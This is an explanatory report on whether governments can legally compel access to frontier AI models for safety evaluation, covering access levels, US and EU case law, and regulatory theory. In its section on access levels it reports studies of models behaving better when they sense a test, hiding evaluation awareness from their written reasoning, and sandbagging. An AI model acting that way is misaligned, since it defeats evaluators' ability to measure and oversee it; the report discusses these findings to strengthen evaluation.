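# Compelled access to frontier AI models for government evaluators: legal powers and the trade-off with cooperation

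## What access to a model means and who asks for it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Governments test such models because some of their abilities, such as finding software flaws or giving advice on pathogens, bear on national security, and because somebody has to check compliance with the safety duties in new laws. Most developers keep these models on servers they control, so a government that wants to test one before release needs the developer to give it access. Most access so far has rested on agreements, but since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to demand it by law. Members of the US Congress have also proposed legal powers, while Britain's business secretary has resisted calls for a law making independent testing compulsory. The legal question is whether a government may require a developer to let it test a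 model, and the practical question is whether it learns more by requiring access or by asking for it.

Five public bodies matter most here. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 CAISI evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. CAISI does this work by agreement with the developers and, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026)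 notes, has no permanent legal standing. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only one of the five with a statutory power to demand access to them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is interested in models that can find or exploit software flaws. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's classified networks.

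### Levels of access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, usually through an API (a programming interface). Evaluators can learn a lot this way. For example, if a model writes working attack code when a tester asks for it, the tester knows it can do so without examining its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

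*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for giving testers more than the ability to query a model. Testers can find failures through queries, but they cannot show that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. When a model declines a dangerous request, they also cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or produced an answer that a separate filter blocked.

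A version with reduced safeguards settles much of that. The developer can provide a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and can also switch off the surrounding filters. The evaluator still only types prompts and reads replies, but now measures what the model can do when its safeguards fail. Users do find ways around safeguards, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed almost all of a model's safety training by retraining it on a few harmful examples. Developers share such versions fairly readily. NIST says they "frequently" give them to CAISI, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the deepest access xAI had given outsiders was an API to a helpful-only or base model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,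 2026) still classes this as black-box access. It puts the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer, in the same class. Reading that text helps a tester tell a real limit from a refusal or a poor effort.

The next kind of access is to internal tools, records and source code. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access because it concerns how the developer built and tested the model, and an evaluator could have it without seeing the model's internals. Evaluators can use the developer's unpublished test results to find what has not yet been tested, and can check the training data for hazardous material that the filters may have missed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would add meeting notes, incident reports and interviews with staff. They argue that with months of such direct evidence, an auditor can catch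 a company publishing only its favourable results or ignoring its own written policy, neither of which a few weeks of API access would expose.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the company's own safety monitors among the things it shared with AISI in 2025. AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some of the failures would have been much harder to find without that access. This is an argument for giving evaluators such access, but it also means that criminals without it could not necessarily have exploited every vulnerability AISI reported.

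Below the records lie the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run it without the developer. White-box access means that the evaluator can inspect or change these internals, and there are intermediate "grey-box" forms, in which the developer reveals, say, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Several kinds of test become possible only here:

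- An evaluator can calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a failure, where a black-box tester has to search.
- Brief retraining, or fine-tuning, shows whether an ability that safety training suppressed is still there. Some developers offer a limited form of this through an API.
- The evaluator can read the model's activations, the internal signals it produces on the way to an answer.

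Casper and colleagues illustrate the last with flattery. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to users who declare themselves liberal or conservative, for as many examples as time allows. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from them at all. If it cannot, that is much stronger evidence that the model is not pandering.

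In 2024 much of the evidence that evaluators need more than black-box access came from image models and openly available language models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks worked well against language models. Newer and better evidence concerns models that can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages of reasoning where the model noted that it might be under evaluation. In Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, the written reasoning showed such awareness 0.8% of the time, while probes of the internals found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, so anyone reading only the text would have missed most of it. Apollo Research tests models for deception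 and would itself use the access it recommends, but the Mythos figures are Anthropic's own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly found that black-box checks could miss deliberate underperformance, that internal probes did better but were fallible, and that a little fine-tuning drew out the full ability.

The last type of access that Hurel and colleagues list is access to the hosting infrastructure, meaning the chips, servers and networks that run the model. An evaluator with this access could examine how well the developer protects the weights from theft and whether customers get the same model that the testers saw. With reliable records of computing power, it could also look for undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to do this eventually, but judge that the kind of audit that would include it is not yet feasible.

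Each deeper level of access makes a leak more damaging. Charnock and colleagues note that even next-word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, states without qualification that developers will not open their models' internals because of the risk to trade secrets. Evaluators can reduce the risk by running white-box tests on the developer's own servers through an interface that prevents copying, or by working on the developer's premises. A government can therefore ask for access to weights without asking for a copy of them, though Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once.

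In practice, access is much more limited. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access any customer had, a few government institutes had more, and access to internals remained rare. Testing time was also short. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, a tester can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

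### Four legal powers

How deeply an evaluator can examine a model is a separate question from what a government can legally require. Public debate often conflates four different powers.

An information power lets the government demand documents, test results or answers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois are of this type, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An access power lets the government's evaluator use or inspect the model itself. The main example is the EU's, which extends to source code. A power to order tests makes the developer run them or submit to an independent tester, and the government may never use or inspect the model itself. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision of this type for the most capable models, but it lapses unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January 2027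 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). An approval power lets the government block, delay or withdraw a release.

A government can have any of these without the others. The US executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but did not compel them to. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the order also conferred no authority to approve or block a launch. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the framework the White House completed that summer for testing models' hacking abilities was also voluntary. A backstop power is one that a government keeps in reserve and uses only when cooperation fails.

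A hypothetical release illustrates the differences. A developer finishes training a model on day 0, tells the government on day 2 and plans to release the model on day 30. The government has one power and uses it immediately. The dates are invented, but the 20 business days for testing in the access row come from the Code of Practice.

| Power | What happens | What the government has |
|---|---|---|
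| Information | Demand on day 3, reply on day 10 | The developer's own test results, with whatever gaps they contain |
| Access | Demand on day 3, connection on day 7 | Some findings of its own in the second week, full results on day 35 |
| Ordering tests | Order on day 3, report on day 24 | Answers to its own questions, from tests that somebody else ran |
| Approval | Decision due by day 30 | Control of the release date, and only the evidence the developer chose to send |

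With the access power alone, the government gets the full results five days after the public gets the model. If it also has an approval power, it can hold the release until day 35. If the law allows a demand for access only once the model is on the market, the evaluators cannot start until day 30 at the earliest. Such a law also does not cover the period from day 0 to release, when the developer's own staff may well be using the model.

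Under an agreement, the testing might have begun before day 0. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development. But an agreement gives the government no way to compel access if the developer refuses.

### The trade-off

Casper and colleagues predicted in 2024 that, without legal requirements, developers would have strong incentives to limit what outsiders could see. The prediction was partly right. By September 2025 AISI and CAISI had asked for and received much more than black-box use of finished products. Anthropic gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and live scores from its safety filters. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists weights or activations among what it shared. Companies can also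 stop giving voluntary access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, so AISI had no role while the company could still change the safeguards before launch.

A government that compels access can test a model whose developer would rather it did not, but it may lose candour, speed and the help of the developer's staff. That help is substantial. OpenAI describes roughly weekly meetings with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and test configurations that its engineers built in response to AISI's results, and Anthropic mentions daily contact at critical moments. Both companies were promoting the voluntary arrangement when they wrote this, but AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* agrees that its evaluations benefited from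 non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It is plausible, but only a guess, that the same engineers would have said less under a legal order. An order can specify a connection and a list of documents, but it is harder to draft one that makes an engineer volunteer which safeguard she trusts least.

In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law for another reason, arguing that a country acting alone could lose access to technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The concern is that a developer might not offer its model in the country at all, even if the testing itself went smoothly.

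Losing staff help would probably hurt evaluators most at the deeper levels of access. A tester with an API connection can do much of the work alone, but fine-tuning a frontier model takes code and settings that the developer's engineers may have spent weeks or months getting right. An evaluator who has to work them out from scratch could easily use up the 20 business days before getting a useful result.

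## The law of compelled inspection before AI

A legislature that compels access to AI models has to respect constitutional limits that courts developed for older kinds of inspection. The American cases concern a warehouse, a plumbing firm, a junkyard, hotel registers and pesticide data, so they apply to AI models only by analogy. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, the Fifth bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the First limits the government's power to make people speak.

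### Searches of business premises

In the 1960s Seattle's fire code allowed the fire chief to enter any building except the inside of a dwelling, as often as necessary, to look for hazards. The owner of a locked warehouse turned away an inspector who had no warrant and no particular reason to suspect a violation, and the city prosecuted him. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that officials may compel entry to the non-public parts of business premises only through a warrant procedure.

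The justices took as their model the administrative subpoena, an agency's written order to produce records. An agency can issue one itself, but the order must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific about the documents, and the company can ask a court to review it before suffering any penalty. The justices saw no reason to give a company's premises less protection than its files. They did not question licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or markets a product. Courts would judge those case by case for reasonableness, which leaves room for a law on testing AI models before release.

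Justice Clark, dissenting, expected owners to refuse often if they were free to. In Portland, Oregon, which inspected homes by consent, occupants refused entry on 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, about one in six. In San Francisco, where the ordinance required householders to admit inspectors, the city recorded fewer than ten refusals in a year. The comparison is rough, since the two programmes may have differed in other ways. An AI developer also has more reason than a householder to stay on good terms with the inspector.

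Eleven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) showed that requiring a warrant need not burden an agency much. A federal workplace-safety inspector had come to an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, which the agency's selection process had picked without any complaint against it. The firm's president refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and the Court upheld the refusal. But it also held that the agency could get a warrant without suspecting a violation if it had chosen the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how many people worked in each industry and how often each kind of business was due for a visit. The Labor Secretary objected that owners would use the delay to hide hazards. The Court replied that an inspector who was refused entry could get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced.

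There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. Someone who takes a federal licence to sell guns knows that inspectors will look at the stock and the books, and so keeps less privacy than other business owners. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, a 1987 case about a police inspection of a vehicle junkyard, the justices set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

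- The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
- Inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme. Mine inspectors, for example, might alert the operator if they had to see a judge before every visit.
- The statute must do the work of a warrant, by making clear to owners that inspections will happen and for what purpose, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

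In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court looked at licences, compulsory records, penalties and the laws of other states to decide whether junkyards were closely regulated. It also considered the age of the rules, but did not treat it as decisive. The justices repeated a remark from an earlier case that a test of age alone would be absurd, because inspectors could then never search new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power without a warrant. A government lawyer defending an AI inspection law would surely quote that remark. But the Court treated junkyards as a new branch of the second-hand trade, which New York had regulated for a long time, and frontier AI has no obvious equivalent to that older trade. State constitutions can also be stricter than the federal one. New York's highest court rejected this exception to the warrant requirement under the state constitution in 1992, according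 to an editor's note on one published copy of *Burger*.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the most recent of the four judgments and the least favorable to inspectors. A Los Angeles ordinance let police read a hotel's guest register on demand and arrest an owner who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The majority thought that providing this chance would be a light burden, since an officer could fill in a subpoena form on the spot and review would be needed only if the owner objected. Federal agencies had about 335 such subpoena powers in 2002.

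Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority answered that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels posed no comparable risk to the public, and that ordinary rules on licences, taxes and bed linen did not make them closely regulated. Little read the judgment as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries (*An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*). Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the exception depended on what people expect when they enter a trade, not on whether the trade is dangerous. He pointed out that lower courts had applied it to nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

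### Applying the search cases to a model

Suppose Congress lets an agency demand access to frontier models. What the Fourth Amendment requires would depend largely on what the agency asks for.

| Demand | Nearest precedent | What the agency would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a released model through an ordinary customer account | What any member of the public can observe (*Barlow's*) | No warrant |
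| Existing test results and safety records | Subpoena for company records (*See*) | A specific, relevant order and review before any penalty |
| A connection to an unreleased or helpful-only model | Hotel register (*Patel*) | Much the same |
| Work on the developer's premises or servers | Warehouse and workshop (*See*, *Barlow's*) | Consent, or a warrant based on neutral criteria |
| Testing as a condition of release | Licensing inspections, which *See* left open | Reasonableness, judged case by case |

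A developer would probably win the argument that frontier AI is not yet closely regulated in the United States. The state laws in force require reports and published safety frameworks, and nobody needs a federal licence to train or release a model. The access law is unlikely to make the industry closely regulated by itself. Los Angeles did not argue that its ordinance did this for hotels, and the majority called that wise. A court might decide differently if Congress first set up licences, compulsory records and regular inspections. Evidence of danger would also help the government, at least under the majority's approach, and the case for treating an industry as closely regulated is stronger for models that can find and exploit software flaws than for hotels.

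An agency may not need the exception, however. Its main benefit is surprise, which matters less for a model than for a junkyard, where a stolen car can disappear overnight. A developer cannot easily change what a model can do while a judge considers its objections. It could hand over a different version, but an order to preserve a dated copy of the weights could guard against that, much as the Court in *Patel* said police could guard the register until the hearing. Surprise would matter more in a search for undisclosed training runs, and an agency could seek a warrant without notice for that.

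Delay is the bigger problem. In the previous section's hypothetical release, the government learns of the model on day 2 and the public gets it on day 30. If the developer objects on day 5 and the judge takes three weeks, the evaluators have four days left before the public release. The Court did not set a timetable for review, so a statute could give the developer a few days to object and the judge a week or so to rule.

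Three other facts could decide a case. The first is how the agency picks its targets. A rule that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power resembles the neutral plan in *Barlow's*, whereas a law that lets an official pick any company at any time resembles the Los Angeles ordinance. The second is the purpose of the inspection, because the relaxed rules apply to inspections that are not mainly meant to gather evidence of crime. If the evaluators routinely passed their findings to prosecutors, the developer could argue for the stricter rules on criminal searches. The third is the penalty for refusing access. In a 1970 case about a liquor dealer, described in *Burger*, the Court disapproved a search partly because the statute punished refusal without authorising officials to enter anyway. By analogy, a law that only fines a developer for refusing access would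 not allow an agency to take the weights.

### Weights and source code as property

A developer would next object that the weights belong to it. American law commonly defines a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it. Unpublished weights and source code fit that definition well. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets where state law treats them as property.

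Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Its complaint was not that the agency read the data. It sued because the law let the EPA use the data when assessing other companies' products and disclose much of it to the public. The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each batch:

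- Before 22 October 1972 the pesticide statute contained no rule on confidentiality. Without an express promise, Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy, and later use or disclosure was not a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets that the company had marked as such. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation.
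- From 1 October 1978 an amended statute set out how the EPA would use and disclose new data. A company that submitted data on those terms, in exchange for a registration, could not complain when the agency kept to them.

On this reasoning, letting an agency test a model or inspect its weights is probably not a taking in itself. A trade secret is valuable because it keeps competitors out, so a developer would lose little even if the agency held a copy of the weights, as long as the agency kept it secret and nobody else could use it. The developer would have a strong case for compensation if the agency published the weights or source code or passed them to a competitor. It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation if it kept the model and ran it for its own work. Justice O'Connor, in a partial dissent, distinguished public disclosure from use inside the agency, but the internal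 use she had in mind was assessing pesticides, not running Monsanto's business.

A confidentiality promise makes a demand for access easier to defend, because it limits what the developer stands to lose. But if a statute guarantees that only testers will see the weights and a later government gives them to somebody else, the guarantee is the developer's best ground for compensation. The government can safely change the terms only for models it receives afterwards. To support such a claim, the promise has to be explicit. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the majority held that a general criminal law against federal employees disclosing trade secrets without authority gave Monsanto no guarantee of confidentiality. Justice O'Connor found that odd, since criminal penalties seemed to her at least as good a reason to expect secrecy.

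The government's case is weakest where the developer gets nothing in return, unlike Monsanto, which received a registration. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, as a benefit for which the government could demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* because that case involved hazardous substances. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court added that health and safety inspections attached to a permit or licence would generally not be takings. An access power tied to an approval scheme is therefore easier to defend than one that stands alone, although it is also a much greater intervention in the market.

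Even a developer with a good claim could rarely use it to stop a federal test. *Monsanto* held that a court should not block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The developer would therefore get money, possibly a great deal, but only after the evaluators had finished.

xAI has made the property argument against California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes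 that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing, and suggests that xAI's argument is stronger for systems released before the law existed, because their developers had no notice of the duty. Monsanto's case weakens that argument, since the company lost on its oldest data even though it had no notice either.

A developer resisting a demand for its model weights could specify the secret more easily than xAI could. But xAI was fighting publication, and a developer would have a much weaker objection to opening its model only to an agency bound to secrecy.

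### Compelled speech

xAI also argued that AB 2013 forces it to speak. This was where it came closest to succeeding, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial public interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than it needs to. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard its appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

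Nine days before that hearing, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court left in place large companies' duty to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that duties to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. If judges drew a similar line for AI, a duty to hand over existing test results would be fairly safe, but a duty to publish a forecast of the catastrophes a model might cause would not.

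An order to give evaluators access to a model raises a different question, because it does not require the developer to state anything. The developer's best argument is that the model's answers are expression, and that training the model to refuse some requests is a choice about what to express. On that view, an order to supply a version without those refusals would make the company produce material it had decided not to produce, such as working attack code. American courts have given computer code some First Amendment protection, so a judge would have to take the argument seriously.

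The government's best reply is that it wants to examine a product. The evaluator writes the prompts and reads the answers in confidence, and nobody takes the answers for the company's opinions. Agencies have long used subpoenas to obtain written documents without anyone treating the handover as the company's speech. For confidential testing, this seems the better argument, particularly if the developer already has the version the agency wants. It would be weaker if the agency ordered the developer to train a new version or to publish the agency's conclusions as the developer's own.

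Confidential tests of AI models have to be justified by the government's need for the results to protect the public. The usual public-interest argument for AI transparency does not fully apply to them. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that filed a brief in the appeal, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens, but the public does not see the results of a confidential test.

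### European limits

European courts also protect against arbitrary intrusion, but they do not always require a judge's approval beforehand. Most of the case law comes from competition inspections, in which European Commission officials arrive at a company's offices and copy its files. In *Hoechst* (1989) the EU's Court of Justice held that such interventions need a basis in law and must not be arbitrary or disproportionate. A measure is proportionate if it can achieve its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden is not excessive. An agency that could answer its question through an API would therefore struggle to justify demanding a copy of the weights.

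In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the same court accepted inspections without a warrant because the company could afterwards ask the EU courts to review the decision on the law and the facts. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because, before the first search, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the inspection decision did not cover. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the court also annulled a long written request for information because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely.

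The European Convention on Human Rights, to which Britain is a party, protects business premises too. In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Czech competition officials had searched a bakery company without a warrant and no court could effectively review the search afterwards.

The EU treaties forbid officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, including trade secrets. In *AKZO* (1986) the Court of Justice added that a company must have the chance to go to court before the Commission gives a competitor a document that the company regards as secret. The EU's procedural regulation for general-purpose models has further safeguards.

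Under *Patel*, an American developer must be able to seek review before it faces a penalty for refusing. But under EU competition law, a company normally has to comply first and sue later, unless a judge suspends the decision. The EU rule would help the evaluator considerably when a model is a few weeks from release.

### What a lawful access power needs

A statute that met all these limits would not have to be long. It would need five things:

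- A clear legal basis. The statute should name use and inspection of the model, since a power to demand documents does not obviously include either. An executive order has to borrow its authority from an existing law, as the first US reporting order did from the Defense Production Act.
- A stated purpose, such as measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, with a rule on when the evaluators may share findings with prosecutors or other agencies.
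- Limits on scope. The law should define the covered models by a neutral threshold, and each order should state the version, the level of access, the tests and the dates. It could also let evaluators question staff privately, as the American workplace-safety law does.
- Confidentiality terms that the developer knows before it hands anything over, covering who may see the weights, whether anyone may copy them and when the agency must delete what it holds.
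- A route to a court. In the United States this has to be open before any penalty falls due, with deadlines short enough that an objection cannot use up the whole testing period and a duty to preserve the model in the meantime.

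## What other industries show about compulsion and cooperation

Even if an access law survived every court challenge, it could leave evaluators poorly informed, because a developer can obey each order and volunteer nothing more. Regulators of factories, banks and airlines have faced the same problem for decades. Political scientists have modelled it, and there are good data on what happened in a few industries.

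### A game between regulator and firm

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models enforcement as a repeated game between a regulator and a firm. In each round, the firm complies or evades, and the regulator is either flexible or enforces every rule strictly. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over.

The example is air pollution in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and for less money. In another, a firm fought the agency for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz put rough yearly figures on these two cases and invented the other two outcomes.

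| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million, emissions fall 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, emissions fall 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million, emissions fall 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, emissions fall 75 tons |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm should evade, because that saves it $1 million whatever the regulator does. The regulator should be strict, because that removes another 25 tons whatever the firm does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the firm pays $3 million for a cut of 75 tons, although both sides would prefer a cut of 100 tons for $2 million.

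Repetition can get them out of it if the regulator plays "tit for tat", starting out flexible, turning strict after any round in which the firm evaded, and relenting once the firm complies again. This works only if the firm cares enough about later rounds. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar in the next round. In millions of dollars, a firm that always complies pays 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² and so on, or 2/(1 − *w*). A firm that always evades pays 1 in the first round and 3 in every later one, or 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Always complying is cheaper than always evading when *w* is above 0.5, and the threshold is the same when the alternative is evading every other round.

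Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for a typical company, based on what companies paid for capital at the time. At that value, always complying costs $10 million in present value, evading every other round costs $11.7 million, and always evading costs $13 million. At 0.4, always complying costs $3.3 million and always evading costs $3 million.

*w* also depends on how likely the firm thinks another round is. If a company would otherwise have a *w* of 0.8 but sees only a 60% chance of dealing with the same regulator again, its *w* is 0.48 and it evades. Firms that are close to bankruptcy or expect the rules to change behave in much the same way.

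Slow detection has a similar effect because it lengthens the rounds. If the regulator needs three years to find out what the firm did, a yearly *w* of 0.8 shrinks to 0.51, which is barely enough to sustain compliance. If it needs four years, *w* shrinks to 0.41, which is too low. A bigger gain from evasion can be worse still. Suppose evading a flexible regulator cost the firm nothing instead of $1 million. The firm could then alternate between evading and complying, paying nothing one year and $4 million the next. That averages $2 million a year, the same as steady compliance, but the saving comes first, so no firm would comply steadily, however patient it was.

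The regulator can also end the cooperation. It gains 25 tons by turning strict on a firm that has already complied, and Scholz notes that regulators tend to crack down on all firms after a well-publicised disaster. The opposite failure is capture. If the regulator valued the political support it got from leniency more than 25 tons of pollution, it would be lenient whatever the firm did, and the firm would always evade.

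In Scholz's second invented example, which explores what makes firms more willing to cooperate, the threshold for *w* starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the regulator lets cooperative firms reach the same goal by methods that cost 10% less. Penalties can lower it about as far, but only if they widen the gap between what evasive and cooperative firms can expect to pay, so raising every firm's fine by the same amount has no effect. The threshold rose to 0.92 when Scholz made monitoring better at finding faults in cooperative firms but no better at catching evaders, because part of the reward for cooperating is that inspectors leave the firm alone. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator should not make its heaviest demands of whichever developer is most open.

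All this is theory. Tit for tat had done well in laboratory games and computer tournaments, but Scholz left fitting the model to real agencies for later.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives similar advice but starts from a different view of human motives. Scholz modelled firms as caring only about costs, while Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many managers want to obey the law and resent a regulator who treats them as crooks. They arranged a regulator's tools in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end, and above it warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally its withdrawal. The regulator moves up only as far as the firm's behaviour requires and comes back down when the firm reforms.

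The pyramid's intermediate steps make the threat believable. A regulator that can only withdraw a licence is unlikely to do so over missing paperwork, and the firm knows it. An AI agency that could only ban models would have the same problem if a developer sent its safety logs a week late. The pyramid also deals with firms that evade the rules every other year, because each new offence can bring a harsher response than the last.

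Scholz reports that Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would never obey. The other 75% would obey only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These percentages were an administrator's impressions and shouldn't be applied to AI companies.

Evidence for the pyramid as a whole is thin relative to its influence. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists several supporting studies, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime that found the clearest effects where agencies combined several kinds of intervention. That finding fits the theory but does not test whether starting with persuasion works better than starting with a fine. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds that escalation is likely to work only if the regulator can align the law and the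 moral views of the people it regulates. Otherwise, a penalty may look like bullying and harden resistance.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for emissions. Companies graded their own progress each year, and nobody checked the grades. By the time of the best-known study of the programme, the association had not expelled a single member for failing to comply.

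King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating firms rose from 130 to 160 over the programme's first years. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that facilities must file with the EPA, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

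Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation in relative emissions a year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, so they were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. But no version of the analysis showed members improving faster than other firms, although toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined for the sake of their reputation and then done little.

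They contrast this with American nuclear power, where operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An earlier study by Joseph Rees credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, they competed less, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The American proposal for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, relies on similar government backing.

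In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a chemical industry representative replied that the industry's association had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

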